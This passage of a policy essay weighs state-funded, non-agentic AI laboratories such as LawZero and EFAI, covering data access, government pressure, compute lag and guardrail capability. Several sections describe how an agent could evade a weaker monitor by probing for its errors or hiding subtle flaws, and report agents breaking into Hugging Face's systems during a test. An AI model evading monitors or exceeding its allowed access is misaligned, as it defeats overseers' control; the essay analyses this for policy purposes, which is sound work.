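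Closing the PDB would be a bad way to fix this. Scientists determine more than 90% of new crystal structures with the help of earlier ones, so restrictions would slow down the people who produce the data. Other countries could also retaliate by closing their own shares. In 2023, the American data centre processed the new structures from the Americas and Oceania, about 40% of the world total. If every country closed its share, the United States would gain exclusive use of that 40% and lose access to the other 60%. Companies would also keep the copies they already have.

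Open data can also limit private control, as the free alternatives to AlphaFold 3 show.

Health records are different because the law already restricts them. Yet even public research that uses them can meet political opposition. In 2025, British researchers were training Foresight, a model that predicts future illnesses, on the records of 57 million people in England. They worked inside a secure National Health Service system and removed names and addresses. The health service paused the project after doctors' organisations questioned whether this use was allowed. A laboratory funded partly by a foreign government would probably face even more opposition.

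A temporary head start is a reasonable compromise for new data. Rubin's two-year head start rewards the scientists and countries that contributed to the telescope. Two years is a long time in AI, even though it is short in astronomy. A government could give its non-agentic AI laboratory new experimental results a year before publishing them, though outside scientists would have to wait that long to check them.

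Governments could also attach conditions to the data instead of restricting access. Williams describes a common free-software licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share it on the same terms. A similar licence for scientific data could require developers to publish any model they train on it. This requirement would be hard to enforce, because copyright usually doesn't protect facts and outsiders can rarely tell what a model was trained on.

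### Do gains in single fields add up?

Scientific data would help with general capability only if learning one field made a model better at others.

Liu and colleagues trained an open language model with nine billion parameters to answer questions about the structures of 1,000 proteins, such as whether two parts of a chain touch. They then removed everything specific to proteins and tested the model on ten benchmarks of spatial, graph, scientific and general reasoning. Its average score rose from 45.1% to 48.3%, and it improved on all ten. Training on random shapes in the same format raised the average by only 0.9 points, and training on shuffled answers slightly lowered it, so the model seems to have learned something from real structures.

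However, the improvement was smaller in larger models. With a simpler version of the training, the gain was 5.4 points for a model with two billion parameters, 4.8 for one with four billion and 3.2 for one with nine billion. As a rough extrapolation from these three models, the gain would disappear at around 80 billion parameters if it kept falling by about one point with each doubling in size. A model from another developer did not improve.

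In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the number of proteins and found the largest gain at 2,000, under 1% of the archive, with no further improvement at 4,000. So even if this kind of training works, it doesn't require a huge archive, and any company can download 2,000 structures.

Transfer between neighbouring fields looks more promising. Microsoft trained its Aurora model on many kinds of atmospheric data and then adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks. In 2025, its developers reported that it beat existing systems on most of the measures they used in all three areas. But waves and weather follow closely related physics, so this success may not carry over to more distant fields.

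Another 2025 experiment, by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, is more worrying for a system meant to explain the world. They trained a network on millions of simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' orbits accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces between the planets, the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits. Scientist AI's preference for short theories is meant to prevent this, since one law of gravity takes far fewer bits than a separate rule for every solar system. LawZero could repeat the experiment very cheaply with its own training method.

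A general Predictor could also use narrow models as tools. When a question depends on a protein's shape, it could run AlphaFold and treat the output as a claim with a known error rate. This would make the Predictor more useful to scientists even without any transfer between fields. Commercial agents can use the same tools, so this would not give a public laboratory a lead.

### The cost of clean data

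The PDB is one of the best-kept archives in science, but its staff still have to correct it. In 2026 they planned to update about 13,000 entries that contain metals, around 5% of the archive, according to RCSB PDB. In 2023, the American data centre spent about $420 checking and annotating each new structure, less than 1% of the cost of a typical experiment. This work is a large part of why AlphaFold's developers could use the archive so easily.

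An archive this clean takes very little work to turn into training material. Liu and colleagues used 12 short programs to produce 14,400 questions and answers from 1,200 proteins, with no human labelling.

Unpublished laboratory results include failed experiments, which journals rarely publish and which would be especially useful to a system that compares theories. But these results would cost much more to prepare, because somebody has to find out what each file contains, which instrument produced it and whether the instrument was working. At the PDB's rate of $420 per record, preparing a million records would cost $420 million, almost twice LawZero's government grant. Language models could do some of this work more cheaply, though they cannot recover details that nobody wrote down.

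A government that wants to help a laboratory build non-agentic AI could therefore start by requiring publicly funded scientists to record these details for every new experiment, including failed ones. Recording them at the time would cost far less than reconstructing them ten years later.

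## Would a state-funded laboratory stay non-agentic and civilian?

A government that supplies chips, salaries and data will expect something in return. Most governments want AI for defence, economic growth and cheaper public services, and agents are more useful than predictors for much of that. Canada and Germany could therefore pay for a non-agentic system, find that it works, and then ask LawZero for an agent. No government has yet funded a large non-agentic laboratory for long enough to show whether this would happen. But the American and British governments have both steered publicly funded AI research since 2025, which gives some idea of what to expect.

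### From predictor to agent

The expensive part of building a frontier model is giving it knowledge of the world, including the probable consequences of an action. An agent needs the same knowledge, and the software that turns a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next costs very little by comparison.

The resulting agent might be slow and clumsy, because the predictor was not trained to act. Its owner could improve it with reinforcement learning. Based on the earlier estimates of training compute, this would add about 16% to the cost of the predictor in the middle case, and between 2% and 60% across the three cases. A government that holds the parameters of a capable predictor has therefore probably already paid most of the cost of building an agent. Bengio's safety theorem would not cover the agent, because the theorem applies only to a Predictor trained and used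 as he describes.

A state could also use a predictor for military purposes without turning it into an agent. *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*, from the defence ministry's science laboratory (Dstl), describes a £1.25 million project for British intelligence analysts, led by a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. The software will recommend which data the analysts should look at first and which new data would be most useful to collect. Scientist AI would do something very similar for scientists by suggesting the experiment most likely to distinguish between two theories. A rule against building agents would not keep a laboratory civilian, so the laboratory would need a separate rule against military work.

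### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs the mission and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, oversees 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy (2025) says the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

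*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, calls for scientific foundation models and agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It requires the Department of Energy to build a platform with predictive models, agents that explore possible designs and evaluate experiments, and tools for autonomous experiments and manufacturing. Prediction is one component of automated research in this plan. If the department adopted a system like Scientist AI, agents would probably be among the system's main users.

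Most of the priority fields sound civilian: manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. Several also have military uses, and LawAI, a legal research group, saw the order as a chance to modernise oversight of such dual-use research. Officials said the programme would draw on data from defence, energy and health agencies, Broadband Breakfast reported. The platform must follow rules on classified information, and outside partners must pass vetting and comply with export controls. These rules might make it hard for a laboratory that joined to publish everything it learned.

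The energy secretary must also review the list of scientific challenges every year, partly to keep it in line with the administration's research priorities. A project that fits the list one year could therefore no longer fit the next. The order provides no money, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and NVIDIA. The order set 21 August 2026 as the target date for demonstrating the platform on at least one scientific challenge. The secretary's first annual report to the president was due on 24 November, but the order does not require him to publish it. One visible product so far is Arcee's model Genesis-Science-1, which will be an agent.

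The plan for the Genesis Mission included agents from the start. It is therefore better evidence of what a government asks for when it designs an AI science programme itself than of whether a non-agentic project would stay non-agentic.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is a better test of whether a funder can change a laboratory's purpose. It is a charity with its own trustees, and it had long worked on defence alongside subjects such as health and the environment. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, is its main funder and awarded it £100 million over five years from 2024.

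In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute. He wanted the institute to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" under leaders who reflected that focus (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). He wrote that its other work "would need to be reoriented" (Computer Weekly, *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*), and he linked further government investment to this vision (BBC, *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*). He acknowledged that the institute was independent but said it had to deliver value for money (The Stack).

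The institute agreed about six weeks later. Employees had by then alleged that Kyle threatened to withdraw its funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September, and the institute removed 78 projects from its portfolio. Some had finished, and the institute closed others or moved them elsewhere.

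Kyle left the job in a cabinet reshuffle that same September, but the institute looked set to keep its defence focus, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). The shift to defence was far from complete, however. *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (Claridge, 2025) listed health and the environment among the main subjects of the institute's October programme, alongside defence and national security. The AI fellows Meta funded in January 2026 were to work on transport repairs as well as tools that defence teams can run offline or inside secure networks, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

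In April 2026 UKRI demanded fundamental changes at the Alan Turing Institute after a review found good science but weak strategy and poor value for money. The recommendations included better governance and a focus on security and defence, according to Arab48's *فشل وضعف في الأداء* (2026). By then the institute had a new chief executive, George Williamson, and its chair had left. A midterm review in November found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

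Charitable status and independent trustees did not prevent any of this, since the institute could hardly survive without its main funder. The pressure continued after the minister who began it left the post. That matters for LawZero because Canada and Germany must both hold elections by the end of 2029, possibly before LawZero has spent its grant.

The case is limited evidence of how a government would treat LawZero. The institute already did defence work and some critics wanted it wound down, so Kyle was changing the balance of a broad programme that looked vulnerable. LawZero has one narrow purpose, and a minister who asked it to build agents would be asking it to publicly abandon that purpose.

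### A new name for Britain's AI Safety Institute

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the institute would concentrate on, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team and a partnership with Dstl, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, partly about using AI in public services.

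The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. Kyle said the AI Security Institute's work would not change. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name simply described the institute's focus better. A written statement to Parliament that day, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), cited the Bengio-led international safety report and kept risks from "the models themselves" within the institute's mission.

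The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. By October 2026 it was testing the latest models and working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government was also considering new legal protections against loss of control, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight, the danger Bengio worries about most. The institute's new name and closer ties with the security services therefore did not stop it from studying this danger, and may have helped it keep its budget. But the institute tests models and does not own one that a ministry could put to other uses.

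### What Canada and Germany think they are buying

The ministers' statements in LawZero's announcement of the grant are the best public guide to what its new funders want. None of the three ministers mentioned defence. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, was the only one to endorse the non-agentic part of the design. He called the design an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents" and noted that Scientist AI does not pursue its own goals. The two Canadians, Evan Solomon and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, spoke of safe or responsible development without saying whether the system should be agentic.

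| Stated goal | Who named it | What a later minister could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Solomon, Wildberger and Bengio | Priority for domestic users, limits on foreign partners, or use by the armed forces |
| Jobs and competitive industry | Joly | Products that companies can sell soon, probably including agents |
| Trust and shared values | Solomon and Bengio | A seal of approval for other developers' agents before the guardrail is accurate enough |
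| Safety | All four | A guardrail that lets the government deploy its own agents sooner |

The requests in the last column are speculative, but each would be consistent with a goal that a minister or Bengio has already named. Sovereignty is the most flexible of these goals. It can mean that Canada should be able to check powerful AI without relying on an American company, which fits LawZero's mission well, but it can also mean that Canada should own whatever AI its rivals own.

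LawZero claims that its non-profit form insulates it from market and government pressures, according to a statement quoted by BetaKit. This claim is much stronger for markets than for governments. A non-profit has no shareholders who can demand profits or sell the laboratory to a company that builds agents, but a government can put pressure on it by declining to renew a grant. If LawZero receives the full C$300 million, the two governments will have provided about 86% of its known funding, counting donations up to August 2025.

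Having two government funders does help. Each provides roughly 43% of LawZero's funding, so LawZero could refuse one and keep more than half its money as long as the other stayed. Its board and advisory council also include Jacinda Ardern and Stefan Löfven, former prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden, whose experience in government presumably helps them recognise political requests.

### Why public money may still be safer

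CERN has kept to non-military work for more than 70 years, as its founding treaty requires, although nuclear-armed Britain and France are among its largest funders. This shows that states can keep such a promise for decades. However, a particle collider has little military use, while a predictor as capable as the best AI systems would be useful to every intelligence agency, so the promise would be much harder to keep.

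Commercial laboratories face more direct pressure to build agents than state-funded ones do, because their customers pay for them. Companies can also abandon promises without outside approval. Google promised in 2018, after staff protests, not to develop AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in February 2025. A government may want agents too, but it doesn't depend on revenue from selling them, so if it sees a reason to, it can afford to fund a system that only predicts.

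A state could want non-agentic AI as protection from other people's agents. Britain's 2026 budget provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. A ministry that fears losing control of agents should not want its main safeguard to be another agent that could fail in the same way, so it would be a natural customer for LawZero.

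The same budget puts £60 million into the first phase of a "Cyber Shield", which will develop agents for cyber defence. A guardrail only blocks an agent if the operator chooses, or is forced by law, to run the agent behind it. Criminals and hostile states will not do that, so defenders also want systems that can respond to an attack within seconds. A non-agentic guardrail could monitor those defensive agents, and governments may well want both.

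### How hard each protection is to undo

A laboratory can protect its purpose in several ways. The table starts with the protection that is easiest to remove.

| Protection | What removing it takes | LawZero | European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use of the model's parameters | A new policy or licence, or one leaked copy | None announced | Licence terms still open |
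| Purpose written into the charter | Usually a vote of members or directors | Non-profit; no ban on agents or military work announced | Non-profit; no ban on agents or military work announced |
| Several funders, none in control | An agreement between the main funders, or the departure of one | Two governments with similar shares, plus donors | Seven states, through a consortium that will own the laboratory |
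| Treaty clause | The consent of every member state | No | No |
| Published methods | Nothing can undo it | Theory papers published | An aim of open science, without detailed rules |

A treaty clause is the hardest formal rule to change, but governments can sometimes avoid its limits by reinterpreting it. The European Space Agency's founding treaty restricts it to "exclusively peaceful purposes". In November 2025 its members approved a satellite programme partly for defence users, reasoning that defence can be peaceful. CERN's treaty leaves less room for reinterpretation because it explicitly excludes work for military requirements. A clause for an AI laboratory should likewise list the specific uses it forbids.

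EFAI has no treaty, and ordinary EU law is easier to change than a treaty. The EU's current research programme was set up for civilian uses, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed opening its successor to dual-use work. Two days before EFAI's launch, the Commission also received a plan for industrial AI that includes defence and space among its six priority sectors, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). The plan does not mention a military role for EFAI. Still, the Commission, which is helping to set up EFAI's consortium, is unlikely to insist on a civilian-only rule unless member states ask for one.

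EFAI's founders still have to create the consortium and the laboratory before work starts in the second quarter of 2027. This is the easiest time to add a civilian-only clause, since no member yet has a military project to defend. The founders could also require a unanimous vote to remove it. A ban on agents seems much less likely, because agentic AI was one of the project's earlier priorities.

LawZero could ask for grant agreements that keep the laboratory non-agentic and civilian. If Canada and Germany each had to consent to any change, a new government in one country could not redirect the laboratory alone, though it could still stop paying. LawZero could more easily refuse a government's demands if it owned its chips and kept enough money in reserve to run them for a year or two. Its announcement does not specify whether LawZero or its partners, Hypertec and 5C, will own the planned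 cluster.

Control over the model's parameters matters most once a predictor is good enough to be worth misusing. LawZero could keep the parameters on its own machines and let funders send questions, so no ministry would have a copy. Its staff could look for patterns of questions that suggest somebody is running the predictor as an agent, and cut off access. A government could pass a law to seize the parameters, but that would be slower and more public than repurposing a copy it already had.

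Publishing the parameters would give up that control permanently, because anyone could then build an agent around the model. Keeping them private would go against the usual meaning of open science. According to Libnanews, EFAI's founders have promised open science but have not settled how they will license their models. Publishing the training method, the code for small models and the test results is a reasonable compromise. If a government later turned the laboratory towards agents or defence, researchers elsewhere could continue the original work, though they would need money for another large training run.

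## How far behind would a public effort be, and when does that matter?

A laboratory can keep its AI non-agentic and civilian but still finish it too late to be useful. On current trends, LawZero and the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) would each be two to five years behind the leading companies when it trained its first large model. A €31.5 billion "CERN for AI" would be about 8 to 16 months behind when it opened. Lags this long would reduce a model's usefulness most if it served as a guardrail and least if it served as a tool for scientists.

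### Money and time

A project falls behind partly because it has less compute. Suppose the leaders' largest training run grows g-fold every year and a project can afford 1/k of it. The leaders were at the project's level t years ago, where g^t = k. Solving for t gives:

lag in years = ln k ÷ ln g

If g is 5, a project with a tenth of the leaders' compute is 1.4 years behind, and one with a hundredth is 2.9 years behind. Doubling the project's compute brings it only five months closer to the frontier, and it needs five times its original compute to get a full year closer.

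A project also loses time between the political decision and a working machine. Each year of waiting adds a full year to the lag if the project fixes its number of operations at the start, but about nine months if it keeps its money and buys the chips at the end, because chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year.

The table assumes that LawZero and EFAI both train their first large model in mid-2028, about a year after EFAI plans to start work, and that the €31.5 billion laboratory opens at the end of 2028. It also assumes that LawZero again spends 80% of its grant on compute and that EFAI uses a quarter of one year's computing hours for its training run.

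| | LawZero | EFAI | €31.5 billion project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run at today's prices, FLOP | 1.2–3.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^27 |
| Leaders' largest run, end of 2026 (projected) | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Lag from money | 3.2–3.7 years | 3.1 years | −0.1 years |
| Lag from waiting | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Total | 4.3–4.9 years | 4.6 years | 1.4 years |

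If the €31.5 billion laboratory could open today, its largest training run would be slightly larger than the leaders', so its lag comes entirely from the two years of construction. For LawZero and EFAI, limited funding accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the lag, so a larger budget would help them much more than opening sooner.

No government has approved the large project, and the EU's budget cycle could delay it much further. In November 2026, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists called for a dedicated AI allocation in the EU's 2028–2034 budget but did not name a sum. They warned that anything left out of the current negotiations will not exist before 2035, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). One signatory, Bernhard Schölkopf, sits on EFAI's advisory committee. The Brussels Times reported that EU leaders will next discuss AI on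 5 February 2027.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares only compute, so it leaves out improvements in training methods. EFAI's mid-2028 model would use about as much training compute as the frontier models of late 2023, but newer methods would make it better than those models.

Ho and colleagues' capability scale allows a rough conversion from a lag in compute to a lag in capability. Fivefold annual growth in compute contributes 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year, about half of the frontier's yearly rise of 0.55. A laboratory that knew all the leaders' methods would therefore be about half as far behind in capability as in compute. LawZero's lag would fall to 2.1–2.4 years, EFAI's to 2.2 years and the large project's to eight months. Learning each method a year late would add about half a year to these lags.

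Europe's existing AI companies provide a rough check on the formula. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, according to CFG. The formula converts this 15-fold gap into a lag of 1.7 years, or about ten months after the correction for methods. CFG puts the actual lag of European models at six to twelve months. The agreement may be partly luck, because a continent's total capacity is a poor guide to how much one company can use for training.

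The lag would be about seven months shorter if the leaders' largest runs at the end of 2026 use 2 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^27. It would be five months longer if a non-agentic model needs twice the compute of an agentic one. Neither figure includes a correction for methods, and the formula also leaves out staff and data. A project that starts from an open-weight model could be less than a year behind, but the safety theorem would not apply to it.

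### What a year is worth

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. The best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and its GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, scores 167. That 17-point gap is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-4 and o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released 21 months after GPT-4.

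If EFAI used the leaders' newest methods, it would be 2.2 years behind, or just over 30 points on the index. In today's terms, that is the gap between GPT-6 Astra and a model somewhere between GPT-4 and o1. The €31.5 billion project would be about 10 points behind. The index includes tests of how well a model acts, so these comparisons are only approximate for a predictor.

An expert forum that the European Commission's AI Office convened in April 2026 described a similar pace. According to Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026), frontier models went from struggling with elementary mathematics and programming to approaching the limits of what current tests can measure in about three years. The forum, which had more than 100 members, said in its report that the next one to two years would probably be decisive for Europe. Some members work for European AI developers,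 which would benefit from urgent public spending.

### Europe's 12 to 18 months

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, said in a report that Europe has "roughly 12-18 months to deliver acceleration and direction" if it wants to help lead the use of AI in industry, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe’s AI lag*. He did not estimate how long Europe would need to match American frontier models, and he said the race was about more than building the largest one. Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* is typical of the press coverage, which made his claim broader than it was.

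His figures suggest that matching them would take much longer. American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and Europe, including Britain, only two, according to Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (2026). By the end of 2026, two American data centres with a combined 2.4 gigawatts should have more AI capacity than all of Europe. Snabe wants to raise Europe's share of world capacity to 15% by 2030. If the American share stayed at 75%, the gap would shrink from 15-fold to fivefold, still equal to a year of growth in training compute.

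Snabe's 18 months end in May 2028. EFAI would be unlikely to have trained a large model by then, and the first gigafactories might not open until spring 2029. The Commission brought his report forward by about four months because AI was developing so quickly. But the report is only advisory, and a public consultation on it runs until 22 January 2027.

### Must a guardrail be as capable as the agent?

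TRT World quoted Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. His main reason is that a weaker guardrail may not understand why an action is dangerous. For example, an agent might order several ordinary chemicals from different suppliers, and a guardrail that doesn't know what they make together would approve each order.

A capable agent can also look for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail misses 1% of harmful plans, and the agent can submit 100 versions of a plan. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Shutting the agent down after the first blocked plan would bring the risk back to 1%. But an agent that understands the guardrail better than its designers do may work out which version will pass and submit only that one.

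The usual reply is that judging an action can be easier than devising it. A club chess player who could not have found a grandmaster's winning combination can still check that it ends in checkmate. Many harmful actions are also crude, such as deleting backups or sending passwords to an unknown server. A guardrail can use extra compute on each decision, read the agent's working notes, and block any action it is unsure about.

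This reply is weaker when the agent is hiding something, because planting a subtle flaw in a large program may be much easier than finding it. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, weaker models caught many harmful actions by stronger agents, especially when they could read the agents' reasoning. They caught fewer as the capability gap grew, or when the agent knew how the monitor worked. Bengio's rule therefore seems too strict for ordinary accidents but about right for capable agents that deceive their operators, the kind he fears most.

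A lag of two years would be a serious problem even under a looser rule. By Ho and colleagues' figures, the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete grows about 7.6-fold a year. With a lag of 2.2 years, a guardrail able to follow tasks that take a skilled person one hour would be monitoring agents that complete tasks of about 87 hours. With an eight-month lag, those tasks would be about four hours long. The guardrail only has to judge one action at a time, but an agent can spread a harmful plan over many actions that each look innocent.

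In its funding announcement, LawZero said it expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for "today's frontier models". By mid-2028 those models will be nearly two years old. A guardrail for them could still be valuable, because many organisations will be running older and cheaper agents. A regulator could also keep agents out of hospitals and power grids until somebody had built a guardrail good enough to monitor them. Hospitals and grid operators would then have to wait for new agents until the guardrail caught up, and the companies selling agents would surely object to a two-year wait.

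A late guardrail would offer less protection inside the AI companies because, as Agenda Digitale points out, they use their most capable models internally before releasing them publicly. The first agents that need monitoring are therefore more capable than any model that outsiders can test against.

### Science with a year-old model

A scientist can benefit from an old model even if a better one exists. Suppose a laboratory is looking for a catalyst, each test takes a month, and 5% of the candidates work. If it tests candidates at random, it will need 20 months on average. If it uses the newest model and 25% of the suggested candidates work, the search will take four months on average, compared with five months for a year-old model with a 20% success rate. The older model would therefore save 15 months, and the newest would save 16.

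Other problems require an idea that the older model never produces. The laboratory's success rate would then stay at 5%, and the model would save no time. A lag also matters if two laboratories are competing for the same patent.

The harder comparison is with the commercial models scientists can already use. A public predictor would have to offer something those models lack, such as reliable probabilities or several explicit hypotheses. It could also stay available in a fixed version for many years, so others could repeat an analysis exactly. None of these advantages requires the newest model, though the probabilities have to be accurate.

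Snabe makes a related argument for industry. He says AI in the physical world also needs engineering knowledge, industrial data and a place to work. As chairman of Siemens, which sells industrial software and equipment, he has an interest in this view, but it is plausible. A factory that has never connected its sensors to a model would probably gain more from doing that than from having this year's model instead of last year's.

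### Would users accept the gap?

LawZero also hopes Scientist AI could eventually replace commercial models. Many users might not notice if it lagged them by a year or so. About one in five companies uses AI, mostly for writing text, marketing and office work, according to Adevărul. An older model can do much of this well enough. But those companies can also choose among free open-weight models, many of which will be newer than LawZero's.

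Customers who want software written or research carried out would have less reason to switch, because a predictor would be older than its competitors and unable to do the task by itself. They might use it for decisions where a confident mistake could do serious harm, such as approving a medical treatment, and use agents for everything else.

A government might accept a larger gap as insurance against losing access to foreign models. In 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals, including customers in the EU, from using certain models, and then withdrew the restriction, according to The Record. Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* reported a warning from Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, that relying on foreign AI would leave European progress "at the mercy of others". A model two years behind the frontier is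 much better than none, but downloading an ordinary open-weight model in advance would be cheaper insurance than building a new one.

A public effort has little room for delay if its Scientist AI is meant to work out how to build a safe superintelligent agent, because the answer would have to come before a company built an unsafe one. If the necessary capability reached the frontier in 2030, a laboratory 2.2 years behind would have its answer in 2032. The expert forum thought frontier AI might match people at every cognitive task within the next decade, but that range is too broad to show whether 2032 would be too late.

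### AI that speeds up AI research

The gap may widen because leading companies increasingly use their best models to develop the next generation. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the share probably did rise.

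On Ho and colleagues' scale, a laboratory with flat compute and access to the newest methods currently falls about five and a half months further behind the frontier every year. Suppose AI assistance doubles the rate at which the leaders improve their methods, and they keep the extra improvements secret. The frontier would rise by about 0.85 units a year and the public laboratory by 0.3. The laboratory would then fall almost eight months further behind each year, and each month of lag would represent about 50% more capability than it does now.

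A public laboratory can use commercial models in its own research, which would recover part of the loss, but the companies would already have replaced those models internally.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models whenever they had access to tools, and said it would resume training once it had more safeguards. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to pace frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

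A two-week pause can reduce a follower's lag by two weeks at most, and by less if other companies keep training. Even if the leaders trained nothing larger after 2026 and methods became six times as efficient every year, EFAI would need about 2.8 years to match them with a flat compute budget, and LawZero would need 2.8 to 3.4 years. Methods would probably improve more slowly if the leaders also stopped their research.

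A slowdown in compute growth would help the €31.5 billion project more. If the compute used in the largest training runs only doubled each year from now on, the project's compute lag on opening day would fall from 16 months to about six.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on which models it covers. OpenAI's September pause applied to models using tools, and a predictor doesn't need tools during training. Governments could similarly write binding rules that limit the largest agentic runs but let non-agentic ones continue. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for a world institution to oversee the AI industry, according to TVN24. Canada funds LawZero, so it would have some reason to support such an exemption, although other countries might suspect that a predictor would soon become an agent.

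### Access to a company's model or machines

A government could also shorten the lag by getting access to what a company has already built. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of experts wrote without company or government funding, considers guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial. It also covers a European frontier project, but concentrates on access to foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. The European Commission has asked its expert forum how Europe could build frontier models, and how it could choose, control and benefit from frontier models, whoever builds them. Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) had already posed much the same choice, and noted that the EU's public supercomputers were poorly suited to building AI models.

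The Record reported that a planned EU blueprint would set criteria for who in Europe can use certain advanced models and lay out contingency measures in case a company or foreign government cuts off access. It also reported that the Commission will explore buying access jointly. Joint purchasing would help hospitals and ministries but do little for LawZero, because permission to send questions to a commercial model doesn't allow anyone to retrain it as a predictor.

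LawZero would need either the model's parameters or time on the company's machines. With the parameters, it could fine-tune a predictor that was only months behind the frontier, though again the safety theorem wouldn't apply to it.

With borrowed machines, LawZero could train a model from scratch without waiting for a data center to be built. A tenth of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, running for 90 days, would provide 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4's training run. That would put LawZero 1.4 years behind the leaders of late 2026 in compute, or about eight months behind in capability if it also knew their methods. At $2 an hour per chip, the computing time would cost about $730 million, more than three times LawZero's government grant. Canada and Germany could pay that, but most of the largest clusters are in the United States, so the American government would probably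 have to agree.
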